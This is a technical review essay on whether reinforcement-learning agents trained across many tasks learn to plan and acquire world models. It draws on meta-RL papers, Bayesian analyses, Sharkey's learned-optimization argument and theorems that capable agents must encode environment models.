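# Do planning and world models emerge from reinforcement learning across many tasks?

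## Reinforcement learning, memory, planning and world models: the terms of the question

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a single agent by trial and error on many different tasks, so that it can pick up a new task quickly and without further training. The agent is a computer program, now nearly always a neural network with some form of memory. Its engineers reward it for good results and let an algorithm adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to its input, but they do not specify how it should approach a new task. Some of these agents nevertheless behave as though they look ahead before they act. The question is whether this kind of training can produce planning, and a model of the world to plan with, when nobody built either into the network.

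The answer depends heavily on how the terms are defined, and "world model" is used especially loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that people use it for learned simulators, video generators, and systems that predict observations and actions together.

### An agent in a maze

At each step, an agent in a maze of square cells chooses an *action*, which is to move north, south, east or west. The *state* is the full situation at that moment, here the agent's cell, the walls and the position of the goal. Each action leads to a new state and brings a *reward*, which is a single number. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained agents in mazes of roughly this kind, with a reward of +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for every time step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. These rewards favor short routes over long ones but don't describe any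 route. The total reward for a route of 25 steps is zero, even if the agent hits no walls.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, or more exactly into a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to raise the expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T],

where π is the policy, r₀ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a given state onward if it keeps to its policy. Cells near the goal have high values and the far ends of blind alleys have low ones.

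An agent that has only learned values can be hard to tell from one that plans. Suppose an agent stores a value for each move from each cell and always makes the move with the highest value. It will take the shortest route to the goal and seem to look ahead, yet it chooses each move only by comparing four stored numbers. This works because, during training, the reward at the goal gradually raised the values of the moves that lead there.

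That trick fails if the maze changes. Suppose the walls and the goal move at the start of every *episode*, one stretch of interaction from beginning to end, and the agent sees only the cells around it. Each new maze is then a new task, and the set of mazes, with the probability of drawing each, is the *task distribution*. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains that in practice the tasks usually share their states and actions and differ in their rewards, starting points and dynamics (what each action does in each state). Here a new goal changes the rewards, and new walls change the dynamics because the same step north succeeds in one maze and fails in another.

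### Model-free and model-based agents

A *model-based* agent has an explicit component, or model, that predicts the results of its actions. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, for example, learns a model and uses it to search ahead before each move. Designers can also use a learned model to generate experience for training, after which the agent's policy picks actions directly, without the model. This is usually called background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning, which is the only kind at issue here.

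A *model-free* agent learns its policy or its values directly from experience. In the maze, a model-free algorithm makes the moves that came before a reward more likely and other moves less likely. No part of the program is designed to predict the next cell.

A model-free agent may still contain a model, because the label describes only how engineers designed and trained the agent. Its neural network can compute many things between input and output, and if predicting the next cell helps to collect reward, training may strengthen the weights that predict it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that such agents by definition lack an *explicit* world model, but that whether they have acquired an implicit one has to be investigated. Zhu also accepts that a policy often has to capture some of the dynamics implicitly to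 act well. An implicit model is only a possibility, though, because the same training could just as well produce a learned shortcut, a rule that gives good actions directly without working through their consequences.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

An agent that faces a new maze every episode needs memory to learn within the episode. Training then involves two kinds of learning at different speeds, which Beck and colleagues call the outer loop and the inner loop.

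The *outer loop* is ordinary reinforcement learning. It draws a maze from the task distribution, lets the agent act there for a while, and adjusts the network's weights according to the reward the agent collected. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

The *inner loop* runs within each maze, while the weights stay fixed. In the simplest version, the agent is a recurrent network, whose internal activity at each step feeds into the next. The network combines its previous activity with its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed, and produces new activity and the next action. This activity can hold a fact such as "the eastern corridor is a dead end" for as long as the agent stays in the maze. The experimenters reset the activity when the maze changes.

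An example shows why the outer loop would favour such a memory. Suppose an agent has 100 steps in each maze and returns to its starting cell whenever it reaches the goal. Finding the goal by searching takes 40 steps, and the direct route takes 10. An agent that forgets the route has to search every time, so it reaches the goal twice, loses 4 in step penalties and ends with −2. An agent that remembers searches once and then walks the direct route six times. It collects seven rewards and loses the same 4, ending with +3 (ignoring discounting and bumps). The agent gets no reward for remembering itself, but weights that happen to keep the route in memory earn more reward, so the outer loop keeps them.

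The word "episode" means different things in different papers. Duan and colleagues hold a maze fixed for a "trial" of several episodes, carry the network's activity over from one episode to the next, and clear it between trials. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, draw a new task and clear the activity at the start of each episode. In both papers, the network's memory lasts for one task.

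After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and give the agent tasks it has never seen. If it still improves with experience, the improvement must come from the inner loop. The inner loop's learning procedure need not resemble the algorithm that produced it. Wang and colleagues stress that the two can differ starkly, for instance in how fast they learn and how they explore, and *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same point about this kind of training generally. This is a second reason not to read too much into "model-free", which describes only the outer loop. The inner loop might consist of stored reactions, or it might amount to building a map and searching it, and we can't tell which from the name of the training algorithm.

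The two loops also suggest where to look for a trained agent's model of its maze, if it has one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) separates the knowledge common to a family of tasks from the identification of the current task. The weights could store facts that hold in every maze, such as that walls block the agent and that a step moves it by one cell. The layout of a particular maze could only be stored in the agent's activity, because the weights were fixed before the agent entered that maze.

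### Where the idea came from

Two papers from November 2016 gave the arrangement its present form. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called their method RL² because it uses reinforcement learning to learn a reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning, though earlier authors had already used the term "meta-reinforcement learning". Both groups tested their agents on simple gambling problems and navigation, among other tasks.

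The idea predates the 2016 agents. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their survey, cites work by Jürgen Schmidhuber from 1987. The closest precursor is a 2001 experiment by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues describe as their starting point. They trained a recurrent network to predict the outputs of a mathematical function, which changed from episode to episode within one family. At each step, they gave the network the correct answer to the previous step. After enough training, the network got better at predicting new functions even with its weights held constant. The 2016 agents received only their last action and its reward, rather than correct answers, so they also had to learn to explore.

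Recurrent networks struggled with broader sets of tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz trace the research from RL² to agents built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, ending with DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. A transformer can use a stored record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, instead of having to compress the past into one running pattern of activity. Researchers call this kind of inner-loop learning *in-context reinforcement learning*.

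Beck and colleagues point out that meta-learning needs far more training data than ordinary learning, and that it fits the learned procedure to the training tasks, which may make it worse at other tasks. The second problem is more serious for the question of planning, because an agent trained only on mazes with the goal in a corner may learn to head for corners rather than to plan a route.

### What counts as planning

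The usual definition in reinforcement learning has an agent plan by consulting an explicit world model. Applied to model-free agents, it would settle the matter by decree. Bush and colleagues, who went looking for planning inside a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, therefore wrote a definition that drops the requirement. A plan, for them, is a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

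- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it then does.

All of this must happen at decision time. The definition is close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, and neuroscientists describe it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. The agent must predict what would follow from its actions, but unlike the older definitions, this one allows any method of prediction.

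This definition requires an agent to evaluate the consequences of possible actions, so a policy does not count as planning just because it picks actions with good consequences. An agent whose network maps an observation directly to a move, without considering candidates or predicting outcomes, does not qualify, however good the move. Bush and colleagues expect an agent that evaluates plans to show signs of doing so, such as avoiding bad plans or improving them.

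An agent that always follows the left-hand wall will reach the goal in many mazes without forming or evaluating a plan. An agent that found the goal once and now repeats the same turns is harder to classify. It may well hold a sequence of future actions that guides it, but it has not compared the route with any alternative or predicted where the turns lead. If the corridor is then blocked, and the agent considers two detours it has never walked from end to end, predicts which is shorter and takes that one, it has planned. An observer who sees only the moves should hesitate to conclude this, because an agent trained with many blocked corridors may have learned a rule of thumb that leads it to take the same detour.

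### Representing, predicting and using

Claims that an agent "has a world model" often run together three things that can come apart.

A *state representation* is an internal encoding of how the world is now. In the maze, it might be a pattern of activity from which an experimenter can decode the agent's position or the walls it has passed. Zhu notes that a representation alone does not specify how the environment changes. An agent could perfectly encode which cell it is in and still contain no information about which cell lies one step north.

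A *world model*, in the sense that matters for planning, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It approximates p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. (Zhu's own definition is broader and also includes representations of structure or state.) The action is essential. An agent that always turns left at junctions may predict very well where it will be next but have no information about what turning right would do. Accuracy alone can also mislead. Zhu gives the extreme case of a network that encodes every situation as the same constant, which lets it predict its own next encoding without error, but the prediction is useless for making decisions. Anyone claiming to have found a world model therefore needs to specify what it predicts and for which actions.

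An agent can have a world model without using it to choose actions. Its network may contain predictive information that has no effect on its behaviour. It may also use the model for something else, most commonly to keep track of where it is. An agent that steps north in a dark maze can work out its new position from its old one and the effect of the step. This requires a world model, but the agent may still choose its next move by a fixed rule. Planning requires prediction, and prediction requires some representation of the present, but an agent can represent the present without predicting, or predict without planning.

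Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different claims. Analysis of the training objective can show what an ideal agent would have to represent, but not that any actual network learned to represent it. Proofs about capable agents can establish that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain information that predicts the effects of its actions, whatever it does with that information. Behavioural tests give only indirect evidence about whether an agent uses such information to plan, because a shortcut can produce the same moves as a plan.

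Inspecting a trained network gives more direct evidence. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from the network's activity. If it succeeds, that is evidence of representation, and also of prediction if the quantity is the outcome of actions the agent might take. In an *intervention*, experimenters alter that activity, and if behaviour changes as expected, that is evidence of use. Bush and colleagues use both methods and, between the two, track how a decoded plan develops before the agent acts, when any evaluation should be visible.

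Agents that are given a simulator have a world model by construction, so experiments on them can only show whether and how they use it. Studies that vary the tasks, the memory or the amount of computation can show what each of the three depends on, provided the experimenters measured it separately. Language models often write out their reasoning, so readers can see candidate plans, but researchers still need an intervention to show that the answer depended on what the model wrote.

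## What training on many tasks asks an agent to compute

An agent that trains on many mazes is not told which maze it is in. It has to act on what it has seen so far, and the outer loop scores its average performance over all the mazes that fit those observations. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this setup connects meta-learning to Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as updating probabilities as evidence comes in. The main theoretical argument that such agents will learn to plan starts from that connection.

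### How training does the work of Bayes' rule

Suppose the goal is in the east in half of the training mazes and in the north in the other half. The first corridor has a lamp in 60% of the mazes with an eastern goal and 20% of those with a northern goal. If an agent sees a lamp there, the probability that its goal is in the east is, by Bayes' rule, (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Nobody has to program this calculation into the agent. Out of 1,000 training mazes, about 400 have a lamp, and in 300 of those the goal lies in the east. If the agent has to predict the direction of the goal, and loses points for giving the true direction a low probability, its best response to a lamp is "75% east". Training moves the weights towards that response because it loses the fewest points over the 400 mazes. Ortega and colleagues call the Bayesian update *amortised* because the outer loop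 does the computational work in advance, and the finished network only has to produce the result. They say that such agents behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model, which is a claim about behaviour.

The agent accumulates evidence in its memory. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss will be heads is (n + 1)/(t + 2) after t tosses with n heads. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses reduce to eleven possible counts of heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict tosses of such coins and plotted its memory states. The states closely resembled the theoretical lattice, which has a node for each combination of head and tail counts.

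### From predictions to actions

The same averaging carries over to actions. Suppose that in every training task the agent can learn from an expert who knows which task it is. An agent that imitates these experts as well as possible will choose its actions with probability

P(action | history) = ∫ P(action | task, history) P(task | history) d(task).

The history is everything the agent has done and observed in the current task. P(task | history) is the probability of each task given that history, which Bayes' rule gives. P(action | task, history) is the expert's policy, or how likely the action is to be the best one if that is the task. The integral multiplies these two probabilities for each possible task and adds up the results. In the lamp example, an expert heads straight for the goal, so the agent goes east with probability 1 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.75. Statisticians call this way of acting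 Thompson sampling.

Reinforcement learning supplies rewards instead of an expert, and an agent that maximises reward should act differently. If only the first choice counts, an agent that goes east three times out of four is right in 62.5% of the mazes with lamps, while one that always goes east is right in 75%. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the reward-maximising agent separately. It takes the action with the highest expected value,

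Q(action | history) = ∫ E[future reward | action, task, history] P(task | history) d(task),

where the future reward assumes that the agent will go on to make the best use of whatever it learns.

The gap between the two formulas is widest when the agent needs to gather information. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example with two doors, where opening the correct one gives a reward of 1, and listening first subtracts 0.1 but reveals which door is correct. The experts already know, so they never listen, and the average over them gives listening a probability of zero. An agent that learns from them opens a door at random and averages 0.5, when it could get 0.9 by listening first. In the paper's other version, nobody can listen, and the reward for a correct choice is 2 for the left door and 1 for the right. Copying the experts averages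 0.75, while always opening the left door averages 1.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Distill or Decide?* that the averaged policy does nearly as well as the expert if the agent is nearly certain of the hidden facts throughout. The first integral is therefore a good approximation if the agent can tell at once which task it faces, but may be a poor one if it has to find out.

### The task as a hidden state

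Decision theorists already had a framework for agents that can't see everything relevant, the partially observable Markov decision process. The agent does best to keep a *belief state*, a probability for each possible hidden state, and to base its actions on it. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, describe meta-RL in these terms, with a full state made up of what the agent observes and the identity of the task, which it never observes. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, point out that the hidden part stays the same throughout a task, whereas in the general problem it can change.

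Every action now changes both the agent's situation and what the agent knows. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the goal could be in any of several cells. The best strategy sweeps through the candidate cells in an efficient order. Thompson sampling picks one candidate at random, walks there, then picks another, and often crosses cells it has already ruled out. Over repeated episodes with the same goal, the best strategy matched an agent that knew the goal from the second episode onwards, while Thompson sampling needed six episodes.

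Finding the best strategy exactly requires considering how the agent's belief might change after every possible sequence of actions, which is infeasible for all but the smallest problems. An ideal reward-trained agent would still have to behave as though it had done this, which seems close to requiring it to plan.

### Sharkey's argument for learned planning

Lee Sharkey made the case that it probably does lead to planning in Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post for the AI safety company of that name. The argument begins with four conditions under which an agent can learn an inner learning algorithm:

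1. The agent's observations correlate with reward.
2. Its observations correlate with its past actions.
3. It has a memory that persists over time.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

If an agent's observations correlate with reward, it can learn to recognise when it is getting closer to something valuable. If they also reflect its past actions, it can judge whether those actions helped. To do that, it has to represent the features that define the current task, since a corridor that leads to the goal in one maze may lead nowhere in another. Memory lets it refine this representation as it acts. Variation between tasks makes these computations useful, because in a single unchanging task the agent could learn a fixed sequence of moves.

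Sharkey argues that ordinary reinforcement learning usually meets all four conditions, even when nobody intends to do meta-learning. In most games and robotics environments, the agent can observe the states that give reward and see what happens after it acts. Capable agents generally have memory because most realistic tasks need it. An agent without internal memory can even store information in its surroundings, though this is harder to learn because the training algorithm can't pass corrections back through the environment. Even solving a single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the starting position varies. With a fixed start, it still counts if the agent chooses its moves partly at random, because the agent then reaches the same place by different routes.

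Sharkey admits that this last point is somewhat pedantic, and it is the weakest of the four. If an agent always faces the same maze and can see which cell it is in, it needs only one stored move per cell, however much its starting position varies. Its training technically covers many tasks, but remembering earlier steps would earn it no extra reward because there is nothing left to discover about the maze. The conditions make inner learning possible, but how strongly training favours it depends on how much the tasks differ in ways the agent can't immediately see.

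Inner learning isn't planning either, as Sharkey says, and the step from one to the other needs a separate argument. The post mentions behavioural evidence and an analogy with the human prefrontal cortex, but Sharkey finds the theoretical reason the most convincing. It starts from the first integral above, the one that averages the best action over possible tasks. An agent can't consider every task it might be in. A standard way to approximate an average over too many possibilities is to take a sample, known as a Monte Carlo estimate. The agent might:

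- imagine a few of the tasks that are most likely given its history;
- work out the best action in each, perhaps by predicting what different actions would lead to;
- choose the action that does best across the imagined tasks, weighted by how likely each task is.

These steps resemble planning. Sharkey attributes the integral to agents trained by reinforcement learning, but Ortega and colleagues derive it for agents that learn from experts. Correcting this doesn't undermine the argument and arguably strengthens it, because the formula for reward-maximising agents refers directly to the future consequences of actions.

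Whether the agent is planning depends on how it works out the best action in each imagined task. If it had stored a good move for each kind of maze, it could imagine three mazes, look up a move for each and take the most promising one. It would have sampled possible worlds without predicting what any action leads to, so it would not be planning in Bush and colleagues' sense.

### Two doors and three tries

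A small task shows how little the objective determines about what an agent computes. A prize lies behind one of two doors with equal probability and stays there. The agent gets three tries and scores 1 each time it opens the correct door. No strategy has an expected score above 0.5 on the first try or above 1 on each later try, so the best possible expected total is 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5.

One agent plans. It starts by giving each door a 0.5 probability of hiding the prize. It calculates that opening the left door first will bring three points if the prize is there and two if it isn't, an average of 2.5. Opening the right door first has the same average. Suppose the agent opens the left door and finds nothing. It raises the probability for the right door to 1, compares "right, right" (two more points) with "left, right" (one more point), and opens the right door.

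Another agent follows a fixed rule of opening the same door after a win and switching after a loss. It remembers only which door it opened last and whether it scored. It also earns 2.5 on average, and if it starts with the same door as the planner, it makes the same choice as the planner after any sequence of events that can occur in this game. Reward alone can't distinguish the two agents, because the objective determines what an optimal agent does but not how it computes its choices.

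The planner and the agent with the fixed rule could behave differently if the game changed. If the prize moved to the other door after every win, both would choose wrongly at first. Once the planner's separate assumption that the prize stays put is corrected, the same lookahead gives the right answer, but the fixed rule has no separate assumption to correct. Training on the original game does not reward an agent for being able to adapt to this change, and Ortega and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour in situations that never occurred in training depends on how its network happens to generalise.

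Alver and Precup trained recurrent agents on essentially this game with ten tries, and the agents averaged 9.5, the best possible score. They also trained another agent, wiping its memory after each try but telling it which task it was in from the second try onwards. It behaved the same way. They conclude that the ordinary agent's memory serves as a belief about which task it is in, and that an agent must also model how the environment works to keep such a belief accurate. The first conclusion is reasonable, although in this game the last door and its result are enough to identify the task. The second is too strong. The rule "switch after a loss" works because the prize must be behind the other door, but an agent can follow it without being able to predict anything from that fact.

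On larger tasks, too, trained agents match ideal Bayesian agents only loosely. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) had reported that the two perform approximately the same computations. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested this more widely by checking whether the internal states of each agent could stand in for those of the other. On several gambling and information-gathering tasks, ordinary meta-RL agents earned close to the best possible return, but their internal states did not correspond well to the ideal agent's compact beliefs. Ortega and colleagues had anticipated this mismatch, since the training objective does not force the memory to be as compact as possible, and training runs with different random starting points can produce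 different internal computations.

Real agents also don't always reach the optimum. Kuo and colleagues built a game with eleven levers, in which one of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives a small reward whose size identifies the best lever (0.3 means lever three). The ordinary agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first but didn't consistently use the information. Ortega and colleagues themselves call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best solution.

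### When stored rules become too expensive

With two doors, a more general computation has little advantage over a stored rule, but the advantage grows with the number of tasks. A maze with k gates, each open or shut for the whole episode, has 2ᵏ possible configurations, which is 8 for three gates, 1,024 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. An agent that stored a separate route for each configuration would need that many entries. If it also has to explore, each gate can be open, shut or not yet seen, so there are 3ᵏ possible states of knowledge, or 59,049 for ten gates and about 206 trillion for thirty. An agent that can search for a route needs only a map, a record of what it knows about each gate, and the search procedure. With enough gates, these take less memory than the stored routes.

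*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) turns this trade-off into a simple model. Training has a total budget P of "optimization power", roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend part of the budget, f(x), on giving the agent the ability to do x units of search while it runs, and the rest on tuning stored responses. If there are N kinds of task and each needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to be divided between them, while the agent can apply its search in full to whichever task it faces. Each task therefore benefits by

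(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose it takes 50 units of training to give an agent one unit of search, which it can use on every task. With 10 kinds of task, using those 50 units to tune stored responses instead would give each task 5 units, so stored responses do better. With 1,000 kinds, each task would get only 0.05 units, so search does better. The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It also notes that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that any penalty on computing time favours working out good responses in advance over searching.

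The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every task needs a completely different policy. If the gated maze is replaced with a row of k separate two-door games, there are still 2ᵏ possible tasks, but an agent can play every game perfectly with "repeat after a win, switch after a loss". Ortega and colleagues make the general point that regularities in the tasks reduce the number of distinct responses an agent has to learn, and that this number grows exponentially with episode length only in the worst case.

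Neural networks seem to be good at finding such regularities, at least when they learn to predict. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on sequences that five independent hidden processes generated together. Tracking every combination of the five would take 242 dimensions of internal activity, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained networks used about 10, though they had no indication that the processes were separate. A network can therefore need to store far less than the number of possible tasks suggests. The gated maze is harder because its gates interact. Whether to turn left at the first junction may depend on a combination of gates much further on, so rules about single gates can't determine the right turn.

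A general solution also doesn't have to involve planning. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on prediction problems such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. The networks acted as if they had memorised each urn when there were few in training, but with many they used a general method that also worked for new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this switch as a trade-off between a solution's accuracy and its complexity. That fits the argument about complexity, but the general method requires no planning, since it only counts the balls of each type and adds a small correction. For intermediate numbers of urns, longer training moved the networks back towards memorising.

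### Approximating the whole average at once

In the same post, Sharkey raises the most important objection to the argument, which is that a network might learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral in parallel instead of working through possible worlds one at a time. Sharkey still thinks the form of the objective suggests some pressure towards planning, but calls the overall evidence weak and leaves open what else planning might require.

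A network can get by without explicit sampling. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to do what the first integral describes. Given a record of interactions with an unknown task, it learned to predict the best action. Textbook Thompson sampling updates the probabilities of all the tasks, draws one task at random, solves it, and acts on the solution. The transformer goes from the record to a probability for each action in a single pass, with no programmed step for drawing or solving a task. Lee and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the result is equivalent to Thompson sampling. On gambling problems with five options, the transformer chose as well from existing data as a hand-written Thompson sampler did.

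The same can happen when the goal is reward. Zintgraf and colleagues trained an agent with one network that summarises its experience as a belief about the task and another that turns the belief into an action. During training, a third network used the belief to predict future states and rewards, which helped make the belief informative. They then tested the agent without this predictor. On the grid with the hidden goal, the agent still searched almost as efficiently as the ideal strategy, and from the third episode it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. The program has no search step for choosing actions. Either training had compressed the results of looking ahead into a direct response to the belief, or the networks had learned some lookahead of their own. The agent's route through the grid is compatible with both explanations.

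## Proofs that capable agents must encode a model of their environment

The moves of the agent in that grid depend on how its surroundings work, whether it looks ahead or only reacts, so an observer can learn about those surroundings from its moves. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can give it goals and see its first move can calculate the probabilities that govern its environment. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it was trained, so it also covers model-free agents.

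### Competence at long goals

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and actions. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). The agent always sees the full state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out mazes with inescapable pits. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

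Goals consist of sub-goals in a fixed order. Each sub-goal specifies a state to reach or an action to take, and whether this must happen now, at the next step, or eventually. "Get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has two sub-goals, so its *depth* is 2. Richens and colleagues write such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. It does best to choose whichever is more likely to work.

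The agent receives a goal and its history and returns an action. A failure rate δ and a maximum depth n describe its competence. On every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

Theorem 1 concerns agents of this kind that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. From those choices alone, an observer can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

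|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at n = 11, 0.075 at n = 101 and 0.024 at n = 1,001. Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 only has to succeed a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so at n = 1,001, the bound is 0.071, slightly tighter than the bound for the agent with δ = 0.1 at n = 101.

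The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so an agent can be that competent without having learned that the event is possible.

### Finding the point where the agent switches

Suppose one cell of a maze is icy, and a step north from it succeeds 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives:

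- move east, then go to the icy cell and try the step ten times, with at most k successes;
- move west, then go to the icy cell and try the step ten times, with more than k successes.

The opening move only commits the agent to one of the alternatives, and after that the agent can't influence how many attempts succeed. It can always return to the icy cell for another attempt, because every state is reachable and there is no time limit. Its chance of meeting the goal is therefore the chance that ten attempts, each with a 70% chance of succeeding, produce the number of successes its chosen alternative requires.

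The observer starts at k = 0 and raises k by one each time. At first, "more than k" is almost certain. At k = 6 it is still more likely than "at most k", by 65% to 35%. At k = 7 "at most k" is more likely, by 62% to 38%. An ideal agent therefore switches at k = 7, and the observer divides 7 by the ten attempts to get 0.7.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but δ limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.1, it still has to switch at 7, because the wrong choice would have only 54% of the best available chance at k = 6 and 62% at k = 7. With δ = 0.5, both mistakes are allowed, so the agent could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts would narrow this range.

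Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for making the step and one for its outcome, and the opening move adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. The depths of 11, 101 and 1,001 correspond to 5, 50 and 500 attempts. To recover the whole model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only these either-or goals.

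The repeated attempts are necessary. Theorem 2 shows that if an agent's goals all concern the next step, even perfect behavior places no bounds on any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result. If east works 20% of the time, it will go north whether north works 90% of the time or 30%. Its choices therefore show how the actions rank, but not how likely each one is to work. A goal such as succeeding more than 6 times out of 10 gives information about that likelihood, because the agent has to compare the action's success rate with a fixed standard.

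Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, and recovered the probabilities using a simplified version of the procedure. With the deepest goals, the average error was 0.155 for the agents with the least experience and 0.031 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, raising the maximum depth from 10 to 50 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but raising it from 200 to 600 made no difference. The remaining error presumably comes from what the agents had got wrong about the environment.

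Every agent in the experiment failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction procedure still worked as long as the agents did well on average. But these agents were model-based. Each built an explicit model from its random walk and used it to plan. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can find an existing model, but provides no evidence that model-free training produces one.

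### Agents that randomise and agents that fail at some goals

Trained policies often choose their actions partly at random, which Theorem 1 doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such policies, but with a looser limit on the error. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the limit rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. The failure rate must also be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or goal, which guarantees at least half of the best possible success rate but reveals nothing about the environment.

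Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the agent has to master. In the formal language, "at most 7 successes in 10 attempts" is a list of 968 alternatives, one for each permitted order of successes and failures. Cifuentes replaced such goals with a choice between just two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. Suppose an ideal agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. Then (1 − P)³ ≥ P and P ≥ (1 − P)⁴, which places P between 0.276 and 0.318. For δ below one half, the error of this method shrinks roughly as log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

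*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirements in a more realistic way. It only requires the agent to do well on average over a set of either-or goals, and it allows random choices. This fits the experiment with 20 states, in which agents failed completely at some goals but did well overall. The resulting guarantee limits only the average error over all the transitions, and longer goals can no longer bring this limit to zero. If the agent's average regret is 5%, the bound never falls below 0.05, however many attempts the goals involve, because an agent that does well on average may still do very badly on a few transitions.

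### When the agent cannot see the full state

Agents trained on many tasks can't see which task they are in, so theorems about fully visible environments don't cover them. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden parts of its environment. Cifuentes proved that the result still holds when the agent receives only partial or noisy observations. Strangely, the proof applies even if every state looks the same to the agent.

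Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals still refer to the true states and there is still no time limit. An agent that can't tell where it is can wander at random, and it will eventually make the icy step as often as the goal requires without noticing. It needs the probability P only to choose its opening move, which commits it to "at most k" or "more than k". If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if slow solutions were penalized, as they are in most reinforcement learning.

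Nayebi's approach is closer to the case of an agent with memory. Each test has a fixed series of actions and a prediction about what the agent will observe as a result. Before the actions are carried out, the agent bets on whether the prediction will come true.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction that always looks the same. If it passed a lamp on the way, the corridor ahead leads to the goal 80% of the time, and if it did not, 20% of the time. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two cases has to bet the same way in both. Even if it randomises, it wins 50% of the time on average when it could have won 80%. Its regret, measured as the shortfall divided by the best possible win rate, is 37.5%. Any agent with a lower average regret on this pair of histories must store in memory whether it passed the lamp.

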